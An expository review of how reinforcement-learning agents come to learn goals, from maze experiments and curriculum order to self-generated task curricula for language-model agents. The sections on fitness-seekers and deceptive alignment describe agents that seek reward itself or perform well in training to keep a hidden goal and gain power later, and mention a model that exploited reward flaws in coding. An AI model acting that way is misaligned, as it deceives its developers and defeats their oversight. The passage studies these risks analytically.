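Every training level has a reward, so an agent that pursues reward itself can do well in all of them. Mallen and Shlegeris analyse this possibility by asking which cognitive patterns training strengthens. A cognitive pattern is a computation in the network that influences the agent's actions, and it gains influence if the actions it promotes lead training to reinforce it.

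For the mouse, picking up a key leads to cheese, cheese leads to reward, and reward strengthens the patterns that produced the behaviour. Those patterns then influence what the agent does after training, which has further effects on the world. Agents with goals at different points along this causal chain can take the same actions in training. Mallen and Shlegeris use the term "fitness-seeker" for an agent whose final goal is influence after training or a close cause of it, such as reward.

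They suggest a reason why varied training might favour such goals. Suppose an agent has no suitable habit for a new kind of task but can work out what would score well. A general motivation to score well helps immediately, so training strengthens it. Each new kind of task strengthens it again, whereas only training on mazes strengthens a habit suited to mazes. They compare this to language models, which learn general patterns more than they memorize particular texts because these patterns help with many texts.

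Errors in the reward, like the yellow floor tile that counted as cheese, add to the pressure to pursue reward itself, because an agent that does so gets more reward in the affected levels than one with the intended goal.

*Physics of RL* reports that in simulations of a toy model, reward-seeking could win even if it was rare at the start, provided that training included enough environments. If the model's assumptions hold, the number needed might roughly follow a power law, with each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplying that number by about the same factor. One reader objected that if reward-seeking works only by drawing on skills specific to each environment, improving those skills directly could be easier. The post also reports that reward-seeking reasoning has emerged naturally in real training, but the simulations don't show how common it should be.

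Mallen and Shlegeris accept that the goal with the highest reward may not always win, because training stops before behaviour is optimal and an agent may never try the behaviour that would earn the extra reward. The intended goal may also have an early advantage if developers make it prominent in training. Kokotajlo points out that the intended goal would itself earn high reward, so anyone who argues for another goal has to explain why training would produce that one instead.

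Behaviour can sometimes reveal which goal an agent has. In what Redwood Research calls an honest test, developers make an AI a credible offer of high reward for harmful or unproductive behaviour. An AI that cares only about reward in the current episode should accept, even if it expects the developers to retrain it afterwards. An AI that wants to keep its influence and an AI with the intended goal should both refuse. The test therefore distinguishes reward-seeking from the other two goals, but doesn't distinguish between those two.

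A developer can also change what a model believes about the reward. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes training a language model on synthetic documents about what its grader rewards. The resulting beliefs conflict with the intended objective, so the method serves the same purpose as a distinguishing level.

### Long-term aims that make training performance useful

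An agent may also do well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and illustrate it with an agent that will cross a grid five times, with only the first two runs in training. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the agent's goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B in the first run, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the other three.

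The example assumes that the agent knows all of this. In *Deceptive Alignment*, the part of the work devoted to this problem, Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for such behaviour:

- The agent's goal extends beyond the next change to its parameters.
- The agent has some model of what training selects for.
- The agent expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* suggests that sufficiently diverse training will force the agent to learn what the training objective is, but this could happen in several ways. Training might change the agent's goal to match the objective. It might instead give the agent the goal of pursuing "whatever this training is for", which relies on the agent's knowledge of the objective. Or the agent might know the objective, keep its old goal, and perform well only to protect that goal. The agent could behave optimally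 during training in all three cases, so training on more levels wouldn't necessarily show which one had occurred.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training in order to gain power later. He argues that if this strategy works, a very wide range of long-term goals would lead an agent to perform well, while the other goals that produce good performance are much more specific. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed AI that understands its situation, is somewhat better than human level and has gone through standard training on diverse, long tasks. This estimate is subjective, and counting goals doesn't show how likely training is to find each one.

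Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt this outcome. A schemer has to work out why performing well in training serves its goal and look for chances to act on that goal, which takes effort that could go into the task. Before an agent understands its situation, training penalizes a long-term goal whenever it leads the agent to give up reward in the current episode. Trying to protect the goal may also fail, because training keeps changing the network. Redwood Research suggests that a rule like "seek reward only while it serves my long-term goal" might erode if its exception never applies in training. But that would leave an agent that seeks reward or influence instead of the intended goal.

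There is a stronger case that deceptive alignment is very unlikely by default. Each training update improves performance on the current batch of episodes, so it doesn't directly favour goals that reach beyond them. Making a short-sighted agent slightly more far-sighted wouldn't yet make deception worthwhile, and it could distract the agent from the current reward. A model pretrained on text also starts with concepts such as following instructions and respecting ethical limits. Directing its behaviour at those concepts may take a smaller change than building a separate goal and a plan to conceal it. If a flawed goal then leads to the wrong action in some training level, training can correct the goal before the agent has any reason to hide it.

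Hubinger and colleagues offer partial replies. Some tasks may require goals that extend across episodes, such as those where an agent's actions have permanent consequences. An agent might also work out what is rewarded in training faster than training can adjust its goal. Pretraining makes this reply less convincing, because the agent can understand the intended goal before it has a strong goal of its own. The disagreement is therefore mostly about when long-term goals appear and how hard training pushes against them, and varying the levels alone doesn't settle either question.

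### Many habits instead of one goal

All of these candidates assume that a single goal governs the agent's behaviour. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward mainly strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training may strengthen a habit such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the view, grab it", even if the robot never thinks about reward.

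He also argues that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and that goal is always the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes a related theory by Quintin Pope and Turner, in which human values are context-activated influences on decisions. For example, a reward that follows a friend's smile strengthens the thoughts that led to it.

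An agent built this way could do well in every training level without a goal that applies to all of them. Kokotajlo calls one version an if-else compromise, in which the AI pursues one goal under some conditions and another otherwise. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model that Anthropic researchers studied, which aimed to exploit flaws in the reward when coding but behaved as intended in chat.

Turner concedes that a broad curriculum could favour thinking about reward, since tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets would all reinforce it. But Mallen and Shlegeris find it plausible that training contains too few kinds of incentive for this to matter. If a thousand environments use only three reward functions, a model with three separate motivations may be able to earn the highest reward.

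For the invariance argument, variety in reward functions therefore matters more than variety in layouts. If an agent already has a habit for each reward function, new layouts add few demands, while new reward functions put more pressure on it to learn something general, which may be reward-seeking. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* adds that the solution an agent learns can depend on which strategies it happens to try first, so two agents trained on the same levels could end up with different motivations.

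### When the stated task varies too

Most UED methods change the level but keep the task fixed. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) introduced ATLAS, which changes both. Its levels are grids of rooms with keys, balls, squares and doors in several colours, and the agent sees only a 5-by-5 area in front of it. A typical task is "go to a ball, then go to a red square".

ATLAS represents each task as a reward machine, a diagram of the task's stages and the events that lead from one to the next. Reaching the final stage earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The agent's network receives an encoding of the current stage along with what the agent sees, so the policy can depend on the task.

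In the main experiments, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues drew tasks and levels independently, which made most pairs impossible, such as a task to open a red door in a level without doors. Domain randomization used most of its training on such pairs, and its agents solved almost none of the problems in a large random test set. Robust PLR and ACCEL, adapted to choose pairs with high estimated regret, did far better. They performed similarly on average, but ACCEL usually did better on the hardest problems. It could edit the task as well as the level, for example by adding a stage or turning a half-finished attempt into a new problem.

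Varying the task discourages all proxies that ignore the task description. If 20 different targets are equally common, an agent that always goes to the red square succeeds about 5% of the time. To do well, it has to use the task description, so it may learn the rule "do the task described". This rule is more useful than any fixed goal because people can give the agent a new task without retraining it.

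However, ATLAS uses the same reward machine to describe the task and to calculate the reward. An agent would therefore take the same actions in every training pair whether it aimed to follow the task description or to get the reward. Subgoals such as exploring rooms and collecting keys also remain useful across many tasks. Even an agent that follows every description exactly may not do what its developers intended. Kokotajlo treats a written specification and the developers' intentions as separate candidates, because a specification can be vague or have consequences that its writers didn't foresee.

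Choosing only solvable pairs can also bring back a misleading cue. When levels and tasks are drawn independently, a level contains no information about its task. But a task that involves a blue ball is solvable only in a level with a blue ball, so once the generator favours solvable pairs, the objects in a level hint at the task. The hint is strongest in the version of ACCEL that starts with one-step tasks in single rooms with one object. There, an agent could learn to go to whatever object is present without using the task description. Levels with several objects should remove that shortcut.

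Furelos-Blanco and colleagues measured how often agents completed their tasks, which doesn't show whether the agents were following the description or seeking reward. A test would need to pair descriptions with programs that conflict with them, such as a description that asks for a ball and a program that rewards reaching a red square. The agent would also need some way to know about the conflict, or it would go to the ball whether it was following the description or seeking reward. Developers would have to keep such pairs out of training, since rewarding the agent for reaching the square would teach it to ignore the description.

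## How the order of training shapes the goal that is learned

When several goals earn the same reward, the order of training can determine which one an agent learns. A curriculum presents some kinds of level before others, so the agent may already have learned a goal when it reaches the later ones, whereas a shuffled mixture includes every kind throughout training.

An early goal is most likely to last if pursuing it still gets most of the reward later in training. Suppose a mouse first trains in mazes where the cheese is always in the corner. If the cheese in the next mazes is a square or two from the corner, a mouse that runs to the corner will often pass over the cheese on the way, so it loses little reward by keeping the habit. If the cheese is instead at the opposite end, running to the corner gets it no reward.

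### Agents trained on one goal, then another

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young trained agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze. Every episode used a new 8-by-8 maze with random walls. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step. The goals came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), for a total of 12 objects.

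Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps, either on a different red or black object or on the same object again. The main analysis covers all 108 agents, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two. They did not use blue objects as second goals because red and blue each use one channel of the image, so blue would largely have repeated the results for red.

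These agents trained in mazes that contained only one object, then had to choose between two objects in the tests. The tests covered all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including a new colour and two new shapes, with 100 episodes per pair.

The agents' choices in these tests were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, like a chess rating, and fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs. The scores predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. That figure comes from a larger set of 298 agents, including some that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

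The scores also show that the agents usually pursued shape more than colour. They were most drawn to crosses and least drawn to black, the colour of the maze walls. But their preference depended on the training object. An agent trained on a red cross mainly preferred crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly preferred red objects.

Chance may also affect such preferences. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that changing only the random seed could switch an agent's preference from colour to shape. Brown and Young used one seed per agent, so their averages over many agents are more reliable than any single agent's ranking.

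### What the second stage changed

Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on the red cross. The same pattern held across the two-stage agents when Brown and Young compared them with agents whose first goal had a different feature. The second stage contained no blue objects or diamonds, so the old preferences didn't reduce the agent's reward and training put no pressure on them to disappear.

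The result differed when the two goals shared a feature. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross ended up with a stronger preference for red. Its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross. The training curves suggest why. When the goal changed, reward often dropped and then recovered quickly, but in some cases it didn't drop, because the agent already pursued a feature of the new goal.

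Reversing the training stages could significantly change an agent's final preferences if the goals shared a feature. For example, agents often had a much weaker preference for crosses when crosses came second. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

### The latent policy gradient model

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million network parameters with ten hidden numbers, which determine a value for each colour and shape. An object's value, *v*, is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability

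p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

The model then simulates training. In its simplest form, where all features learn equally fast, each step raises the values of the goal's colour and shape in proportion to

(1 − τv) × p(1 − p)

The constant τ reflects how imperfectly the agents pursue their goals. Learning stops when *v* reaches 1/τ.

For example, suppose stage one rewards a red cross and stage two rewards a red ring. If all values start at 0 and τ is 0.5, learning stops when the goal's value reaches 2.

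| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Red cross in total | Red ring in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Red ring only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

When stage two begins, the red ring already has a value of 1 because it is red. Training adds only 1 more, split equally between red and ring, so the ring shape ends with half the value it would have had without stage one. Learning is also slower at first, with an initial step about 40% as large as a new agent's. At the end, the agent still prefers the red cross, although stage two rewarded only the red ring. If stage two had used a blue ring instead, the ring would have started with no value and the order wouldn't have mattered.

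The early preference lasts in this example because stage two never tests it. Suppose the stage-two mazes also contained a red cross that earned nothing. In the model, the agent would at first go to the cross 67% of the time and to the ring 24% of the time. The first step would raise the ring's value about three times as much as it would without the cross, and lower the cross's value by nearly the same amount. The value of red would barely change. The unrewarded cross makes the maze a distinguishing level, because the old goal now leads the agent away from the reward.

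### How well the model predicts behaviour

In the full model, some features can be learned faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another. When fitted to the data, the model assigns crosses about twice as much value as red after training on a red cross. All 298 agents share the model's 57 free parameters. The table compares its prediction error with that of simpler models. An error of zero would mean a perfect match to the observed choices.

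| Model | Error, all agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Uses both stages, ignores their order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |

No model that adds up separate feature values could get below 0.125 on the full set, so the fit is good. Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, which is strong evidence that early training matters. Ignoring the order makes little difference overall, but more when the model predicts two-stage agents from one-stage ones.

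The mix of goals may partly explain why order matters so little. For 48 of the 96 two-stage agents in the main analysis, the goals share no feature, and for another eight they are identical. Only the other 40 have the partial overlap that produces order effects. Brown and Young also suggest that their model may not yet fully capture these effects.

The study used one type of network, one training algorithm and simple mazes, with at most two training stages. The model also assumes that colour and shape contribute separately, so it can't represent an agent that seeks red crosses but is indifferent to other red objects and other crosses.

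### Learning order in a shuffled mixture

A network learns some examples before others even when the data is shuffled. Wu (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, found that image classifiers learn examples in a highly consistent order without a curriculum. What a network learns first can slow its later learning. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where common features slow the learning of rarer ones.

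*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) analysed this effect for the usual classification loss. Each picture's influence on training is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. A picture that the network gets right with 99% confidence has a fiftieth of the influence it had at 50%. If the network reached that confidence using an easy cue alone, it can learn little else from that picture. This helps explain why ERM tends to learn easy cues.

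A chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves illustrates the problem. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no mistakes on the book's games, so training does not push it to learn chess, even though the book contains the information needed to do so.

To counter the effect, Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty that discourages overconfident outputs. On the coloured digits with colour reversed at test, this raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% without using environment labels. The network still learned colour and followed it when the digits were missing. But it was less confident about colour and had also learned shape, which usually determined its answer when both were present. The result shows that the effect can be controlled, but because they chose the penalty's settings using the test environment, it doesn't show that a developer could do this without such data.

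There is a similar obstacle to learning the red ring, because an earlier feature already earns much of the reward. But a wrong goal may be harder to correct than a wrong cue, because an agent that fails isn't shown the correct answer. A classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 1% gets an update proportional to 0.99, close to the maximum. For an agent that reaches the goal 1% of the time, the corresponding factor, p(1 − p), is only about 0.01.

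### A corner-seeking stage without a curriculum

Agents can also pass through a wrong goal when the mixture of levels never changes. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, used a version of Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. In one typical setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random position in the rest. Training went through three stages, with long plateaus and fairly sudden changes between them:

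1. The mouse moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if that was on a shortest route.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

If training had stopped during the second stage, the mouse would have had the wrong goal. But when later rewards counted for slightly more, mice trained on the same mixture went directly from the first stage to the third.

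Elliott and colleagues explain the stages as a trade-off between simplicity and regret. Their theory describes an idealized learner that prefers a simple policy until it has seen about *n* episodes, where

n / log n = extra complexity of the better policy ÷ regret it saves

If the better policy saves a tenth as much regret, the learner needs slightly more than ten times as many episodes to switch. In the experiment, a measure of the policy's complexity rose each time the stage changed, as the theory predicts. However, Elliott and colleagues haven't established exactly how the idealized learner relates to ordinary training.

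The agent stopped seeking the corner here because doing so repeatedly reduced its reward, while its preference for blue diamonds did not reduce its reward in stage two. By this reasoning, a generator that makes distinguishing levels more common should shorten the corner-seeking stage.

### When a curriculum helps

Curricula usually make little difference to classifiers. Wu tested thousands of orderings and found that, on standard image collections, random order did at least as well as easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy order. Easy-to-hard order did help when training time was short or the data were noisy. But early data can have lasting effects in classification too. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), classifiers that began with an altered dataset still had lower test accuracy after long training on the correct one.

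Order can matter much more to an agent's skill. In *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026), agents trained on segments of the game's first level in their original order won 94.7% of the time, and those trained in random orders won 89.0%. Agents trained in reverse order won only 48.5% of the time, and four of the ten runs failed almost completely.

Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, give a possible reason. They analysed a simple agent that has to hit a target but is penalised for effort. Curricula have little effect if every attempt earns a reward based on how close it was. If only near hits earn a reward, the agent may learn to save effort by doing nothing, which they call quitting. A good curriculum starts with conditions that make hits common and tightens them once the agent is past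 the point where it would quit, because the agent can still get stuck if they are tightened too early. The order of training can therefore lead an agent away from a bad solution or strengthen it.

### Comparing a curriculum with a shuffled replay

Brown and Young set the training stages by hand and changed which object was rewarded between them. A regret-seeking generator changes the levels but keeps the reward the same, so their results don't show how its sequence of levels would affect the learned goal. An agent could learn a proxy goal early, in ACCEL's simple first levels, but ACCEL also searches for levels where the proxy fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ACCEL can prevent goal misgeneralization, but ACCEL differs from domain randomization in both which levels the agent sees and their order, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of order.

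A replay experiment could separate the two. Portelas, Hofmann and Oudeyer (2020) ran a similar experiment on skill in *Trying AGAIN instead of Trying Longer*. They recorded how an adaptive curriculum chose obstacle tracks for a simulated two-legged walker, then used the record to train new walkers from scratch. These walkers mastered an average of 43.5% of the test tracks when trained in the recorded order and 44.3% when the record was treated as one unordered pool. For a walker with shorter legs, the figures were 13.5% and 14.5%. Walkers trained on random tracks mastered only 20.9%, or 2.5% with shorter legs, even with twice as much training. The choice of tracks mattered far more than their order, but Portelas and colleagues didn't test what goals the walkers had learned.

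The same comparison for goals could use Cheese in the Corner:

1. Train a mouse with ACCEL and record every maze it trains on, in order and with repeats.
2. Train new mice from scratch on the same mazes, some in the recorded order, some in shuffled order and some in reverse.
3. Finish every run with the same period of training on a single shuffled mixture.
4. Put the cheese in many different positions in unseen mazes, and measure how often each mouse reaches the cheese and how often it goes to the corner.

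The shared final period would help separate lasting effects from the influence of the most recent levels. That influence can be large. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), models trained on reasoning problems did relatively better on whichever problems came last, hard or easy, but neither order matched uniform mixing overall.

If mice trained in the recorded and shuffled orders learned the same goals, ACCEL's advantage would come from its choice of mazes, and a fixed mixture with the right proportions could replace it. If the recorded-order mice went to the corner more often than the shuffled-order mice, an early goal would probably have persisted. If they went there less often, the order would have helped. Comparing the recorded-order mice with the original ACCEL mice would show whether it also matters that the levels respond to the mouse's own failures.

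The comparison would need many random seeds and should include only mice that are equally good at ordinary mazes, so that a lack of skill isn't mistaken for a wrong goal. It would also need to check each network's ability to keep learning. Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that networks trained on adaptive curricula can lose variety in their internal representations, so a mouse might keep an old goal because its network has become worse at learning. Another set of runs could keep the ordinary mazes in their recorded order and move only the distinguishing ones to the beginning or the end, which would show how much their timing matters.

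## Whether the comparison holds for language-model agents

The mice in Cheese in the Corner start with random networks and learn everything from their mazes. A language-model agent has already learned a lot before reinforcement learning begins, because developers first train a large network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text (pretraining). They then use reinforcement learning to improve the network at tasks such as solving problems, writing code, searching the web or operating other programs.

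A language-model agent goes through both kinds of training in turn. Pretraining resembles classification, because every position in the text has a correct next word and the developer minimizes an average loss over pooled data, as in ERM. The reinforcement learning that follows resembles the mouse's training, because the model produces its own data and a reward scores the result. How closely this stage resembles UED depends on where the tasks come from.

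### A fixed pool of tasks

The simplest arrangement is a fixed collection of problems that a program can check, such as sums with known answers or coding exercises with tests. A typical training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a problem from the pool.
2. Let the model write several answers, often eight or more.
3. Let the program check them, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. Subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Make answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

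This is domain randomization with problems as levels, except that the last step makes it slightly adaptive. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a right answer scores about 1 − p and a wrong one −p. The average squared score is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This is the learnability score, so problems that the model solves half the time have the most effect on training. Some versions also divide by the spread of rewards within the group, which evens out the problems' weights, but the model still learns nothing from a group whose rewards are identical.

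A fixed pool therefore runs out of useful problems as the model improves. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) started from a model that other researchers had trained on about 136,000 problems until its performance levelled off. Continuing that training for another 3,600 GPU-hours raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by only 0.49 points.

### A pool whose difficulty adapts

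Zeng and colleagues replaced the fixed problems with 400 hand-built environments. Each environment is one type of problem, such as sorting numbers or solving Sudoku puzzles, with a program that generates new problems and checks the answers. Each also has a difficulty setting, which for sorting controls the length of the list. The setting adapts separately in every environment:

1. Begin with the easiest problems.
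2. Generate problems across the current range of difficulty.
3. Track the model's accuracy on the hardest problems in the range.
4. After enough attempts, make the range one step harder if that accuracy is at least 90%.
5. Drop the easiest problems once the range becomes too wide.

To test the adaptation itself, they trained four models on 256 environments at once. After 400 steps, the hardest difficulty setting reached ranged from 0 to 12 across environments. Models trained on a fixed difficulty range of 0 to 20, which covers all of those settings, consistently did worse. With all 400 environments, adaptive training raised the levelled-off model's benchmark average by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours. That comparison changed both the problems and the adaptation, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

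The rule increases difficulty when the model succeeds, but it doesn't search for failures as a regret-seeking generator does. If one Sudoku in a thousand had an unusual feature that misled the model, accuracy would stay above 90% and the rule would move on to harder puzzles.

### A challenger that writes the tasks

The arrangement closest to UED trains a language model to write tasks for a solver. In a method described by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, a single model plays both roles:

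1. As challenger, the model writes a short program and an input for it.
2. Python runs the program and records the output, which rejects programs that fail.
3. As solver, the model makes several attempts to predict the output. Other tasks require it to find an input that produces a given output, or to reconstruct the program from examples.
4. The challenger's reward depends on how often the solver succeeded, and the solver's reward on whether it was right. Training updates the model for both roles.

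*R-Zero* (2025) also starts without human-written tasks, but it uses two copies of a model, a challenger and a solver, and has no program to supply correct answers. As Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe it in *R-Diverse*, the challenger trains against a frozen solver and then writes a set of questions. The solver answers each question several times and then trains to give its most common answer, which serves as the label.

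Later methods extend the idea to agents. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies it to questions that require searching, and *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applies it to choosing and calling software tools. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the challenger and solver, so it can include tasks that have no automatic check.

### What the challenger's reward selects

In Absolute Zero, if the solver succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the challenger receives

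1 − p when p is between 0 and 1, and 0 when p is exactly 0 or 1

In R-Zero, s is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, and the challenger receives

min(s, 1 − s), minus a penalty for repetition

This reward peaks when half of the attempts agree. Acikgoz and colleagues likewise give the full difficulty reward around 50% success, and less on either side. Prism, the method in Mishra's *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026), rewards somewhat easier questions. Its reward peaks at 75% and is zero below 50% and above 90%.

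The table compares these rewards with true regret on a solvable task where success earns a reward of 1. It leaves out repetition penalties and bonuses for variety. For R-Zero and Prism, the success rate is the rate of agreement with the most common answer.

| Success rate | Regret | Learnability | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Prism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 | Cannot occur | Cannot occur |
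| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero's reward rises and falls with learnability. Absolute Zero's matches regret unless the solver never succeeds, but a limited number of attempts blurs the match. With eight attempts, a solver whose true success rate is 10% fails every time in 43% of cases, and the challenger then gets nothing. The challenger's average reward for a task with true success rate p is

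1 − p − (1 − p)⁸

which is largest when p is about 26%. In practice, then, this challenger also does best with tasks that the solver manages fairly often.

In Absolute Zero and Tool-R0, a task that the solver never gets right earns the challenger no reward for difficulty, so both methods, like learnability, miss tasks where an agent always follows the proxy. The rule has a practical purpose because, as Acikgoz and colleagues point out, a task is probably ambiguous or impossible when no attempt matches the challenger's answer. A maze program can calculate whether the cheese is reachable, but no similar check guarantees that a task invented by a language model can be solved.

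R-Zero and Prism base the challenger's reward on how much the solver's answers agree, not on whether they are correct. A question that the solver always gets wrong can still earn the challenger a reward if the wrong answers vary. But if the solver always gives the same wrong answer, as one that follows a proxy might, the challenger earns nothing, just as it would if the solver were always right.

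### How self-made curricula go wrong

Suppose an R-Zero solver answers a question ten times. Five answers are 12, four are 15 and one is something else, and the correct answer is 15. The challenger gets the highest possible reward because exactly half the answers match the most common one. That answer, 12, becomes the label, so training rewards the wrong answer. If the solver learns to answer 12 every time, its accuracy on this question falls from 40% to zero while its agreement rises from 50% to 100%. The reward favours questions with split votes, where the most common answer is least likely to be right.

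*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes how such loops can amplify spurious correlations over repeated rounds. Its remedy, R-Few, gives the challenger a few human-written examples and mixes human data into the solver's training. The table gives the average over nine benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning.

| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
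|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of a human dataset | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the dataset | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, the whole dataset | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Self-generated questions account for most of the gain, so wrong labels don't ruin the method. But a small amount of outside data helps, and the smaller model still does much better with the whole dataset. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest where formal programs check the results and weakest where a model assesses itself. Absolute Zero avoids wrong labels by letting Python compute the answers, but this restricts its tasks to code.

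A curriculum can lose variety even when its labels are correct. R-Zero penalizes questions that share wording with others in the same batch. Li and colleagues found that this penalty fell during training, as intended, but questions increasingly resembled those from earlier rounds, and questions within a round increasingly needed the same reasoning. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels are worded differently but solved the same way, much as a set of mazes can have different walls but always have the cheese in the corner.

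To detect this repetition, Li and colleagues had a second model translate each question into a short program, then compared the programs with each other and with those from earlier rounds. With this change, a 4-billion-parameter model improved over five rounds and averaged 52.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks, while R-Zero averaged 49.1% and usually levelled off or declined after three rounds. Mishra, who calls the problem curriculum collapse, divided a human-written set of mathematics problems into 128 regions and gave the challenger a bonus for questions in neglected regions. This method, Prism, did best on six of seven benchmarks. Both methods need an outside definition of which questions count as different, just as ACCEL needed someone to make the cheese's position adjustable.

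A task can also teach little even if it has a correct answer and differs from the others. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that easy problems dominated training on a mixed set. Training on medium problems alone gave comparable or better results overall, and better results on medium and hard test problems. Learning from hard problems alone was much slower because successes were rare.

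Researchers disagree about whether the challenger needs to learn. According to Sancaktar and colleagues, training the challenger as well as the solver brought no substantial benefit in the Absolute Zero experiments. Acikgoz and colleagues found that a fixed challenger couldn't sustain improvement in tool use, and that the two roles needed separate networks. Absolute Zero used one network for both roles, which may explain part of the difference, though the tasks differ too.

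### Results in unseen environments

The invariance argument predicts that training in more environments helps in new ones. Zeng and colleagues tested this by setting aside 50 of their 400 environments. They trained four models on collections of 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others and tested them on 2,500 problems from the 50. Accuracy rose with each larger collection for every model. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so extra problems of the same type did not make up for a lack of new types.

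Sancaktar and colleagues trained two models on 20,000 problems each, one using a single coding environment and the other using four, with 5,000 problems from each. The four-environment model did better on mathematics, which neither had trained on. On coding, it was slightly worse with one attempt per problem but better with ten.

Zeng and colleagues' environments differ more in their problems than in how the model interacts with them. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adding tasks, which changes the goal, from adding environments, which changes the available actions, their effects, or what the agent observes. By that definition, many of Zeng and colleagues' environments would arguably count as tasks, since the model always reads a problem and writes an answer.

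Transfer is much weaker when the rules of interaction change. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained each agent in one of five environments and tested it in all five. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), question answering with search results (SearchQA), crafting in a text game (TextCraft), household tasks (AlfWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The table shows the change in score, in points, for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

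| Trained in | 3B, same environment | 3B, average of the other four | 7B, same environment | 7B, average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| AlfWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |
| **Average** | **+50.7** | **+3.3** | **+41.5** | **+3.4** |

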